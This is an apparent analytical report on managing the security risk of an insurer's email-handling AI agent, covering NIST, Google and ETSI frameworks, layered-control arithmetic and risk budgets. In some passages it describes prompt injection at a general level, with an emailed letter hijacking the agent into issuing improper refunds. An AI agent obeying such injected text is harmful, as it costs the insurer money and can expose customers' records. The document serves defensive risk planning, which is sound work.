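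Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Google's team said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Several were security companies, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, later traced the attack back to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, which the attackers had access to between March and June. From there they got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

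No defence at the model would have caught this attack, because the attackers sent their queries directly to Salesforce with valid tokens. There was no hidden instruction for a trained model to resist and no prompt for a classifier to scan.

The identity company Okta reported that an ordinary control, accepting connections only from approved network addresses, blocked an attempt to use a stolen token against its Salesforce account. At other companies, tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced what the attackers could export, and an alarm on bulk exports might have cut the theft short. Customers could also have kept secrets out of their support records. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and had to replace them all.

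Supplier checks look weaker in this case. A customer that sent Salesloft a security questionnaire in July would probably have learned nothing useful, because Salesloft didn't yet know about the intrusion. The customer's own restrictions on the token did not depend on Salesloft's security, which is a good reason for the insurer to put similar restrictions on every connection its agent uses. One theft can't establish how common such attacks are compared with prompt injection, but it shows that an insurer could lose its customer records even if it bought the most resistant model available.

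### Priorities in NIST's Cyber AI Profile

An organisation needs a way to decide which of the many available controls to put in place first. NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 security outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The organisation chooses how to achieve each outcome, such as tested backups. A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector or technology.

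In the draft Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues give each of the 106 outcomes a proposed priority in three focus areas. "Secure" covers the protection of AI systems, "Defend" covers the use of AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resistance to attackers who use AI. A rating of 1 means high priority, 2 means moderate and 3 means "foundational". The insurer's agent falls mainly under Secure, but the Thwart ratings also matter because attackers who use AI can target the agent's platform like any other system.

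| Outcome | Secure | Thwart |
|---|---|---|
| Managed identities and credentials | 1 | 1 |
| Least privilege and separation of duties | 1 | 1 |
| Protection of stored data | 1 | 2 |
| Protection of data in use | 1 | 3 |
| Configuration management | 1 | 3 |
| Logs for continuous monitoring | 1 | 1 |
| No unauthorised software | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of networks from unauthorised access | 2 | 1 |
| Protected and tested backups | 2 | 3 |
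| Software maintenance, including patching | 3 | 1 |

The ratings are easy to misread. Patching gets the lowest priority rating under Secure, because the draft identifies nothing about AI that changes how organisations should patch, but it gets the highest under Thwart, because attackers can use AI to target badly maintained code. An insurer that looked only at the Secure column might put off its patches, even though the draft states that "foundational" does not mean low priority. A high rating also doesn't always mean a new kind of control is needed. Stored data gets a 1 because AI systems depend so heavily on it, but the recommended protections are the encryption and backups that any other software needs.

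Megas and colleagues call the exercise subjective and base it on field observations and expert judgement. The ratings therefore suggest an order of work, but nobody could use them to calculate how much risk each outcome removes.

NIST may drop the ratings. It received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, many of them complaints that the scheme was unclear. In April 2026 NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) set out four options: keep three levels with better definitions, add a fourth, replace priority with a measure of how far AI changes each outcome, or have no ratings. NIST preferred the last. Its reasons include the differences between sectors, possible conflicts with other profiles that an organisation uses, and how quickly AI priorities go out of date. It also worried that when a security team used the Profile to support a request for money, the lowest rating could count against something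 the company urgently needed.

That last worry seems to me a good reason for the insurer to record its own priorities and explain them, whatever NIST decides.

 

The Profile is still some way from final. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and closed the comment period on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides from its April meeting, lists an initial public draft, a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" after the terminology changed in the autumn. For now, the insurer can use the draft as a checklist, but it shouldn't base spending decisions on numbers that NIST wants to remove.

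### What the control overlays add

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that produce the results described in the Profile. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies use it voluntarily. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the relevant controls, setting values that the catalogue leaves open, changing the wording where necessary and explaining how each control applies.

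NIST (2026) gives examples in an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast outcomes such as machine failures. Under the overlay's least privilege control, organisations would set minimum access rights for models and data pipelines as well as for people. Other listed controls cover preventing data from leaving the network, checking software integrity and tracing where components came from. In a sample of eleven controls, NIST planned to add explanation to all of them and set an open value for one, vulnerability scanning, but not to change the basic requirement of any. This fits the view in NIST's April slides that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for any software.

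The outline assumes that the organisation already has a risk-management process and the SP 800-53 baseline for moderate-impact systems in place. An insurer that lacks these ordinary controls can't use an overlay as a substitute for them.

The insurer will also have to wait for the overlay it needs most, the one on agents. NIST planned to publish it last, after an introductory volume and volumes on predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. It hoped to issue drafts of the first two volumes by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. Until the agent volume appears, the insurer has to adapt the controls itself.

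### Google's SAIF and the European standard

Google's catalogue of controls is part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). Google matches most controls to the risks they address and states whether the model's creator or its customer can apply them, which makes SAIF a quick way to divide the work. Google assigns all three agent controls, which cover permissions, user approval and observability, to the customer, so the insurer can't assume that its provider has applied them. However, SAIF is a company's guidance and sets no minimum that an auditor could test.

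ETSI EN 304 223 is a formal European standard for the security of AI models and systems, which the standards body ETSI completed in December 2025. It grew out of a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles across five stages, from design to the disposal of data and models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It addresses developers, system operators and data custodians, and the insurer would count as a system operator. Among other things, operators must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, which would include prompt injection.

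| Document | Arranged by | Status | Main use for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Security outcomes | Preliminary draft | Finding gaps in its security programme |
| SP 800-53 overlays | Individual controls | Outline; no agent volume yet | Detailed settings, once published |
| SAIF | Controls matched to risks | In use; Google updates it | Dividing work with the provider |
| EN 304 223 | Stages of a system's life | Published standard | Requirements for contracts and audits |

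EN 304 223 is the best of the four for a company that needs a document to cite in a contract today. Meeting it doesn't by itself establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, for which other standards bodies are writing separate standards. None of the four documents specifies how much risk will remain after an organisation follows all their recommendations.

### Multiplying the layers

To estimate that remainder, the insurer has to combine the failure rates of its layers. Suppose that 2% of injection attempts get past the model's defences and hijack the agent, and that platform controls stop 90% of hijacks from causing harm. If the two layers fail independently, the share of attempts that cause harm is

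0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Of every 1,000 attempts, 20 become hijacks and 2 become harmful events.

This assumes that the platform controls are always switched on. In practice someone may raise the refund limit for a test and forget to restore it. Suppose the controls are misconfigured 5% of the time, about 18 days a year, and stop nothing during that time. The share of hijacks that cause harm is then 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1, or 14.5%, and the share of attempts is

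0.02 × 0.145 = 0.0029, or 0.29%.

The 18 days produce more than a third of the year's harm. Even if the controls were perfect on all the other days, 0.1% of attempts would still succeed.

The 0.29% figure assumes that attacks arrive evenly through the year, which is optimistic. Someone who discovers that large refunds are going through will send more emails until they stop. If half of the year's attempts fell within those 18 days, 1.1% of all attempts would cause harm, nearly four times as many.

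The 90% needs similar caution because attackers can learn which requests platform controls let through. A refund limit blocks only requests above it, so an informed attacker asks for slightly less. A larger share of hijacks then succeeds, but each one costs the insurer less. A rate of harmful events doesn't reflect this improvement because it counts a £40 refund the same as a £4,000 refund.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

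The miss rates of separate layers can be multiplied only if an attack that gets past one is no more likely than usual to get past the next. Suppose the insurer uses two filters on incoming mail, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of attacks will get past both. If both filters learned from the same examples of attacks, they will tend to miss the same emails, so the share that gets past both is likely to be higher than 1%.

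Correlation measures this tendency on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that the filters always fail together. For two filters with the same miss rate *m* and correlation *r*, the share of attacks that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second filter catches 90% of attacks on its own, but only 45% of those the first misses.

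| Correlation | Share of attacks that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A weak control can therefore add more protection than a strong one if it works differently from the controls already in place. If the insurer replaced the second filter with an unrelated check that missed half of all attacks, the two together would miss 5%, slightly less than the two similar filters. One such check might be a rule that compares each refund with the customer's payments, since its result doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the email.

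The insurer can measure the overlap by running the same 1,000 test attacks through both filters. If each filter misses 100, independent failures would produce about 10 shared misses, while 55 would indicate a correlation of 0.5. The result holds only for attacks like those in the test. An attacker who knows about both filters will look for emails that pass both, which raises the real overlap.

Different kinds of control can fail together too. If one administrator's account can change both the mail filter and the refund limit, a thief with that account can disable both. An insurer that assumes the layers fail independently should check who can switch off each one, as well as how each one detects attacks.

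### Where the next unit of money does most good

Starting from the 0.29% example, the insurer can compare several improvements.

| Improvement | Attempts that cause harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29% |
| Halve the attacks that get past the model, from 2% to 1% | 0.145% |
| Halve the hijacks that working platform controls miss, from 10% to 5% | 0.195% |
| Find a misconfiguration within 1 day instead of 18 | 0.205% |

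Halving the model's failure rate reduces harm the most, but it is more useful to compare the reduction per unit of money spent. The insurer can't retrain its provider's model, so it would have to change models or buy another filter, then retest the whole system. To catch a misconfiguration, it could write a small program that requests a forbidden refund every morning and raises an alarm if the payment system accepts it. That may take a few days' work and removes almost 30% of the harm in this example.

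The table also covers only injection. Suppose six of every ten improper refunds start with an injection and four with a stolen credential. Halving the model's failure rate against injections would prevent three of the ten, while a payment rule that blocks half of all improper refunds, whoever requests them, would prevent five.

This is the main argument for putting basic security ahead of AI-specific products. NIST's discussion essay supports part of it by noting that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. The Drift theft also supports it. In addition, security staff already know how to install and test basic controls, whereas buyers of AI filters often have little evidence beyond the seller's own figures.

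The opposing view is that basic security misses attacks that work through language. Some commenters told NIST that prompt attacks and training-data risks go beyond what standard controls cover. A customer can use a letter to trick the agent into paying a false claim even when the credentials are valid, the network connection is permitted and the software is fully patched. Megas and colleagues also compare two services that retrieve information. One uses ordinary database queries, which let the organisation control exactly what comes back. The other searches by meaning, which makes it harder to control what the system shares.

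Both views are right about different attacks, so the order of spending depends on what the insurer already has. If its agent shares a key with other systems or can export the whole customer database, it should fix those faults first, because they are cheap to fix and make every kind of attack worse. After that, another network control will do little about small, plausible refunds under the limit. Further money is better spent on a more resistant model, injection tests that use the insurer's own mail, or rules that check each claim against the payment records.

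## Risk appetite, risk tolerance and risk budget

Each check the insurer adds will usually prevent less harm than the one before, so at some point it has to stop adding checks and bear the losses that remain. To choose that point sensibly, it must first decide how much loss it will accept. Organisations state this in increasing detail as a risk appetite, a risk tolerance and a risk budget.

### From a broad statement to a measured amount

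Risk appetite is the broad statement of how much and what kind of risk an organisation is willing to take. Senior leaders set it because it depends on the organisation's goals. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) is a guide to fitting security into enterprise risk management (ERM), which covers all of an organisation's risks together. It allows leaders to express the appetite in words or numbers, and to leave the cybersecurity part to a senior security officer. In one of its invented examples, a retailer's customers expect reliability, so its risk appetite is that "service disruptions must be minimized" on its websites. That statement is too broad to determine whether a two-hour outage is acceptable.

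Risk tolerance turns the risk appetite into a measurable limit for a particular objective or system. In the retailer's case, regional managers may allow outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. A tolerance can carry a condition. In another NIST example, a university expects students to lose laptops and finds that preventing the losses would probably cost more than the laptops are worth. It tolerates losing up to 10% of them, but only if it bans sensitive university data from students' devices.

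*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) gives two official definitions of risk tolerance. The first is an organisation's readiness to bear the risk that remains after it has responded. The second, from the US Office of Management and Budget, is the acceptable variation in performance relative to an objective. An auditor can't compare readiness with a log of refunds, so the insurer uses the second definition, which can be measured. Under either definition, a tolerance has to be more specific than the appetite and stay within it, and the law may require a lower one.

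A risk budget is a stated amount of residual risk over a stated period, divided among systems or components and checked against use. The term is less settled than the other two, although software teams have long used a similar "error budget" for the failures a service may have. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for software that monitors the risk of AI systems in operation, gives each component a maximum allowable risk and defines the total budget as the sum of these limits. It measures risk as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The components are datasets, hardware and models, which the paper describes as a first approximation. The insurer is more likely to lose money through its tools and credentials, so it would divide its budget differently.

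Dividing a budget makes it stricter. Suppose the insurer allows $70,000 a year for improper refunds and $30,000 for exposed customer records. If it expects to lose $80,000 on refunds and $10,000 on records, the total is within $100,000, but refunds are $10,000 over their limit. Banerjee and Raju require every component to stay within its own limit, so the insurer would have to reduce its expected refund losses or openly decide to move some of the allowance from records to refunds. With only a total limit, a badly run component could use up the allowance that a well-run one had left.

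### The insurer's three statements

The insurer's statements for its customer-mail agent might read as follows.

| Level | Statement |
|---|---|
| Appetite | We accept small, correctable payment errors in return for faster answers to customers. We have a very low appetite for exposing customers' medical information. |
| Tolerance | At most 1 refund in 1,000 may go to someone who is not entitled to it, counted each quarter. The agent may open only the records of the customer whose email it is handling. |
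| Budget | Over any 12 months, the agent may carry an expected loss of at most $100,000 and at most a 1% chance of a loss of $10 million or more. |

The insurer's appetite for exposing medical information is "very low" rather than zero because an agent that can open medical records can also leak them. If the insurer had no appetite for exposure, it would have to disconnect the agent from those records. NIST's example university has "no appetite" for losing sensitive data, and it can meet that standard on students' laptops by keeping the data off them.

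The tolerance defines "small" and "correctable" in terms that staff can count, but it doesn't measure how much money is at stake. One improper refund in 1,000 could cost almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the size of the refunds, and a refund rate doesn't include the harm from a stolen database. The budget expresses these harms in one unit over one period. The board sets the amounts based on what the company could bear. For instance, the agent's annual savings might cover a $100,000 loss, while a $10 million loss would force the company to raise new capital.

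An expected loss is the average of the year's possible losses, weighted by probability. In most years the insurer would lose less than this average, but in a few it would lose far more, and the limit on large losses is meant for those years.

Any system whose true expected loss is within the insurer's limit also meets the limit on large losses, because a 1% chance of losing $10 million would add $100,000 to the expected loss and use up that limit by itself. The separate limit on large losses is still useful because nobody knows the true expected loss. A team that estimates it from last year's refunds will leave out the theft of the whole customer database, which has never happened. To check the limit on large losses, the team has to estimate that risk too.

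### Spending budgets and capability thresholds

A spending budget limits what an organisation pays for staff, software and controls. In NIST's guidance, senior leaders give direction on capital and operating expenditure separately from their statements of risk appetite. Spending more on controls often reduces how much of the risk budget is used. For example, if the insurer spends $30,000 a year on a rule that compares claims with payment records, its expected loss might fall from $130,000 to $90,000, which would bring it back within its risk budget.

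Accountants can add up what a department has spent, but the insurer has to estimate how much risk it is carrying. The insurer could be over its risk budget for a whole year and lose nothing, if it ran a badly protected agent that no attacker happened to target.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that, once a model reaches it, requires the developer to add safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that such thresholds should come in pairs. When a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching one. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is AI that speeds up research enough to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

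A model can be far below every such threshold and still exceed the insurer's budget, because refunding the wrong person takes no unusual ability. A model above a threshold could fit within the budget if the insurer gave it no access to payments or records. The insurer therefore can't use a provider's statement that a model is below its thresholds as an estimate of losses from refunds.

### What the standards leave to the organisation

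Four international standards are relevant to the insurer's decision. ISO 31000 gives general guidance on managing risk, ISO/IEC 27005 covers information security risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI. Organisations can't be certified against these three because they contain guidance rather than requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems, the policies and routines through which an organisation oversees its AI, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets them.

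NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers AI risks in general, including safety and fairness. Its Cybersecurity Framework gained a Govern function in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026). Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, notes that customers, investors and regulators tend to see organisations that follow this framework as more secure and responsible. On 22 October 2026, NIST published a draft revision of SP 800-221, the guide by Quinn and colleagues, titled *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026).

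| Document | What the organisation should do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Define the scope and context of its risk management, and the criteria for judging risks | How much risk it may take |
| ISO/IEC 27005 | Set criteria for accepting security risks, and have risk owners accept what remains | The scales and the acceptable level |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Apply the ISO 31000 process throughout an AI system's life | Its criteria for AI risks |
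| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess and treat AI risks, assess effects on people and society, and have management accept the remaining risk | The level that management may accept |
| AI RMF | Determine and document its tolerances, and document the remaining risks to buyers and users | The tolerances |
| Cybersecurity Framework, Govern | Establish, communicate and maintain statements of appetite and tolerance | What the statements contain |
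| SP 800-221, draft Revision 1 | Pass system risks up to the enterprise through risk registers | The limits at each level |

None of the published standards and frameworks prescribes a number, and the abstract of Witte's draft mentions none. NIST states that its AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and the figures in its other guides, such as the retailer's four hours, are illustrations. Leaving the number open is sensible because an error rate that is harmless in an agent that drafts brochures could be intolerable in one that handles medical claims. A regulator for a single industry could set a number more easily, and NIST advises organisations to use their sector's existing criteria where they exist.

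It also means a certificate reveals little about how much risk a company accepts. Two insurers could both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates while one accepted a thousand times the expected loss of the other. A customer or business partner who wants to know a company's limit has to ask for it.

The documents also differ in whose risk they cover. An insurer could write appetite and tolerance statements under the Cybersecurity Framework that mention only its own losses. Under the core of the AI RMF, it would have to document the remaining risk to the people who buy or use a system, and so consider what a leak would do to its customers. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses the same question through its impact assessment. NIST has matched the outcomes of the AI RMF to the clauses of the ISO standard, so a company that works through one can reuse much of the material for the other.

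Witte's draft explains the value of using risk registers to combine risks that separate teams handle, which the owner of one agent can't do alone. A register lists risks with the likelihood, impact and planned response for each. Each system has a register, managers combine these for their part of the organisation, and senior staff merge the results into an enterprise register. Leaders then rank the risks in it to produce a profile of those that matter most to the whole organisation.

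The combined register can change the decision. Suppose the insurer runs six agents, each with an expected loss of $100,000 a year and an equal budget. Every owner is within budget, but the company expects to lose $600,000 a year. If all six agents use the same provider's model, one new kind of injection could work on all of them in the same week. Someone has to compare the six registers to notice the total or the shared weakness. Quinn and colleagues observe that organisations often have no mechanism for this comparison, and that the information senior managers receive is often either a vague map or too much data to use in practice.

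### Who may accept the remaining risk

In many companies nobody can say afterwards who agreed to a risk. NIST SP 800-37, which sets out how US federal agencies authorise computer systems, gives that responsibility to an authorising official, usually a senior person responsible for the system's budget or for the work it supports. The official decides whether the agency may run the system and accepts the remaining risk. The official can have others prepare the evidence but can't delegate the decision, which must consider risks to individuals and other organisations as well as to the agency.

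The insurer has no authorising official, but it needs someone in an equivalent role. Quinn and colleagues list the official among those who manage risk at the level of a single system. Private-sector roles at that level include the risk owner, the named person with authority to accept a residual risk and answer for it.

The head of claims is probably the best person to accept the mail agent's risk, because their department benefits from the agent and they can switch it off. The security team should supply evidence and give its opinion. If it also accepted the risk, the claims department would gain from a higher refund limit while the security team answered for the losses. The provider can't accept the risk for the insurer, although a contract or an insurance policy may make someone else pay for part of the losses.

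The owner should be able to accept risks only within the agent's budget. The head of claims could accept risks within that budget, the chief risk officer could decide on anything above it, and the board could decide on anything that might exceed the limit on large losses. Managers can get round such rules by dividing a large risk into several small ones and accepting each separately, so the chief risk officer needs to add up the accepted risks as well as review each one.

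A written acceptance should let a stranger work out later what the owner agreed to and why.

| Element | Entry for the mail agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent with its current model version, instructions, data sources, tools and refund limit; no other use |
| Owner | The head of claims, by name |
| Evidence | Injection tests on the insurer's own mail, with the number of attempts; tests of the payment controls; the loss estimates; known weaknesses that nobody has fixed |
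| Expiry | Six months after signature, or sooner if the provider changes the model, the insurer adds a tool or a harmful event occurs |
| Conditions | The daily refund cap and the overnight hold on payments stay on; the agent stops issuing refunds if either fails a test |

Most of these entries have counterparts in SP 800-37, where the decision comes with terms and conditions and either an end date or a schedule for review. The evidence entry addresses a common omission. Quinn and colleagues report that, after installing controls, organisations usually do little analysis of whether the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. Without that analysis, the owner accepts the risk not knowing whether the controls reduced it as much as the designers hoped.

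An expiry date matters more for an agent than for most software because the provider updates the underlying model. If the acceptance had no end date, the head of claims could still be answering in 2029 for a model that the provider replaced in 2027. A risk register has too little room for the history, analysis and accountability for each risk, so NIST recommends keeping them in a longer risk detail record.

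The owner also needs to be free to refuse. According to the National Law Review, the ten practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026 include a structured risk assessment before deployment, and deployment should start or resume only once leadership is satisfied. If the insurer has already announced the launch date and dismissed the staff who used to answer the mail, the head of claims will find it hard to refuse.

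### Limits on acceptance

Some uses are illegal however small the expected loss, so Banerjee and Raju put the legal check before the budget. The EU AI Act, for example, prohibits employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If the insurer wanted to monitor the mood of its call-centre staff in Europe, it couldn't justify this by showing that the system would fit within the budget of $100,000 a year.

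The Act allows other systems but classes them as high-risk. Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical limit, but it requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to add controls for those it can't eliminate. A company therefore can't stop reducing risk when it reaches its budget if a feasible design change would reduce it further. The requirement covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which an estimate of the insurer's own losses doesn't measure.

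These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The mail agent is probably not high-risk, because it only settles complaints, and the Act's list covers insurers' use of AI to assess risks and set prices for life and health cover. That would change if the insurer let the agent adjust health premiums. The insurer might then also have a provider's duties, because it assembled the system and put it into service under its own name, even though it bought the model from someone else.

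Losses that fall on other people are a harder problem for a risk budget. Suppose a hijack exposes the medical records of 500 customers, and the insurer spends $40,000 on letters and legal advice, which is within its budget. A customer whose employer learns of a psychiatric diagnosis may lose far more than $40,000, but that loss counts against the budget only if the customer sues and wins. None of the 500 agreed to the risk, and few would have known that an AI system was reading their mail.

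The insurer can improve on this by counting harm to customers at its full value, whoever ends up paying. Banerjee and Raju's definition allows this because it considers both the harm an outcome causes and the number of people it affects. But a medical secret has no market price, so an analyst who wants the agent to pass can assign it a low value. A separate limit in plain units, such as the number of customers whose records the insurer expects to expose in a year, is harder to manipulate. The insurer could also tell customers about the agent and let them have a person handle their case instead, which would give them some of the choice that a budget leaves out.

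### Whether a budget licenses harm

Some people will object to setting a budget at all, because the insurer decides in advance that a certain amount of harm to its customers is acceptable, and it keeps the savings. Staff may also start to treat the budget as an amount they are entitled to use up. If the expected loss is $60,000, someone will suggest raising the refund limit because there is $40,000 left.

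A common argument for writing down a risk limit is that every organisation running an AI system that cannot be fully secured already has one. For example, an insurer that decides against a second filter has accepted the attacks that filter would have stopped, even if nobody discussed risk when making the decision. Stelling and colleagues make this argument about AI developers. They say that a company without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find it hard to examine. An explicit limit also makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards.

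I find the reply convincing as a reason to write the limit down, but it doesn't justify the amount. A company that states openly that it will expose 500 medical records a year is easier to criticise than one that says nothing, but it may still be wrong to expose them. The reply also depends on someone outside the company seeing the number. If the budget stays in a confidential file, customers are no better able to object than before, although an internal auditor or a regulator with access to the file can still use it. The insurer can address the problem of entitlement more practically by treating the budget as a ceiling and also requiring the owner to make any cheap improvement, even when the agent is well below that ceiling.

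### Risk tolerance in AI developers' frameworks

A December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, suggests that companies rarely state a limit. The team examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which describe how each company will identify and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework did not mention the subject to 100% if its treatment was exemplary, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all the results for consistency.

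Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for setting a risk tolerance were lower still. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine companies scored below 10%.

Most of the developers did better at describing in words what they want to prevent. Meta scored 75% on this criterion because it lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but does not specify a tolerance for loss of control over its systems. OpenAI defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

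None of the developers combined severity with probability, and no company scored above 10% on that criterion. OpenAI's definition, for example, leaves unclear how likely such a harm would have to be for the company to find it unacceptable. The developers also explained almost nothing about how they choose a tolerance, such as whether they consult the public. None set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as the team's example of a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

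Some of the frameworks also allow the risk limit to change. OpenAI and Anthropic both included clauses that allowed them to judge their safeguards against what competitors do. If one developer lowers its standards, the others can do the same without having to state that they now accept more risk.

The scores need some caution because they measure what companies publish, so a developer with a strict but unpublished limit would score the same as one with none. SaferAI also took the criteria from an earlier paper that shares an author with the assessment, and it helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it scored. It assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Low scores are also less surprising for catastrophes that have never happened than they would be for refund fraud, where an insurer has years of claims data. But anyone can check the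 documents and see that the probabilities are missing, without relying on fine judgements about scoring. The insurer is therefore unlikely to find a tolerance in its provider's framework that it could adopt as its own, and even a well-written one would cover mass casualties rather than improper refunds.

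## Calculating a risk budget

The insurer's budget allows its mail agent an expected loss of at most $100,000 over 12 months and at most a 1% chance of losing $10 million or more. Checking the agent against those limits requires an estimate of its risk. The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in finding believable numbers to use.

### The loss formula

The expected yearly loss is the product of five quantities:

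messages a year × share carrying an attack × share of attacks that hijack the agent × share of hijacks that cause harm × mean loss per harmful event.

| Input | Insurer's value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a year | 200,000 | 200,000 messages |
| Share carrying an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 20 attacks |
| Share of attacks that hijack the agent | 2% | 0.4 hijacks |
| Share of hijacks that cause harm | 10% | 0.04 harmful events |
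| Mean loss per harmful event | $1.45 million | $58,000 |

The 2% and 10% are the failure rates from the earlier example of combining layers, and the share of emails carrying an attack is a guess. The mean loss of $1.45 million assumes that 90% of harmful events cost $0.5 million and 10% cost $10 million (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45). These costs include investigation, letters to customers and legal advice.

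To check the limit on large losses, the insurer first calculates the chance that one attack leads to a $10 million event, which is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0002. The chance of at least one such event in 20 attacks is 1 − 0.9998^20, or about 0.4%, so both limits are met.

If ten times as many emails carry an attack, the insurer can expect 0.4 harmful events and a loss of $580,000 a year. The chance of a $10 million event becomes 1 − 0.9998^200, or 3.9%, so the agent exceeds both limits although its defences are no worse than before. A much smaller rise would also use up the budget, because the expected loss passes $100,000 at 35 attacks a year. The chance of a year without a harmful event is 96% at the lower attack rate and 67% at the higher one, so the insurer can't quickly tell from its losses which rate it faces.

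About $40,000 of the $58,000 comes from the $10 million event, which the insurer would expect once in 250 years. Leaving that event out would lower the estimate to $18,000 and make the risk look comfortably low.

If attacks succeed in bunches, as when a fraudster sends many copies of an email that worked, the formula for expected loss still works, but the calculation of the yearly chance doesn't, because it treats each attack as independent. The formula covers only injection through email, so other routes need their own lines in the budget. Suppose the insurer puts the yearly chance of a stolen token exposing the customer database at 0.3% and the cost at $10 million. That adds $30,000 to the expected loss, for a total of $88,000, and brings the chance of a $10 million loss to about 0.7%.

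### FAIR and simulation with ranges

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for making this kind of estimate in money. It divides risk into how often losses happen and how large they are. The yearly frequency of losses is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the share that cause a loss, called "vulnerability" in FAIR. The insurer faces 20 attempts a year and has a vulnerability of 0.2%.

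FAIR divides the size of a loss into primary loss, which the organisation suffers directly, and secondary loss, which comes from other people's reactions. A wrongly paid refund and the staff hours spent investigating it are primary losses. A regulator's fine is a secondary loss, as is the income lost when customers leave. Analysts estimate the probability of secondary losses separately, because most small errors never reach a regulator or a newspaper.

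Analysts usually enter a range for each input instead of a single value, and a computer then simulates many years. For each year, it picks a value from each range, picks how many harmful events occur and what each one costs, and adds up the costs. After 10,000 simulated years, the analyst can average the yearly losses and count the years in which they exceed $10 million.

The ranges can change the decision. Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that each of these inputs lies between its low and high values:

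| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of emails carrying an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of attacks that hijack the agent | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Share of hijacks that cause harm | 4% | 10% | 25% |

Suppose also that the inputs are independent and lognormally distributed, so each is as likely to fall below half its central value as to exceed double it. The result can then be calculated exactly rather than approximated by simulation. The median expected loss is still $58,000, but the 90% range runs from about $3,400 to $990,000, and the mean is about $257,000. The true expected loss has a 38% chance of exceeding $100,000. The mean probability of a $10 million event is about 1.6%. The insurer is therefore within both limits on its central estimates but exceeds both once it accounts for its uncertainty.

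The average is higher than the middle estimate because the expected loss could be much further above that estimate than below it. If there are ten times as many attacks as the insurer thinks, its expected loss is $522,000 higher, but if there are a tenth as many, it is only $52,000 lower. An expected loss is an average over everything the insurer doesn't know, so the board should compare the $257,000 average with its limit. The $58,000 middle estimate would be the expected loss if every guess were right.

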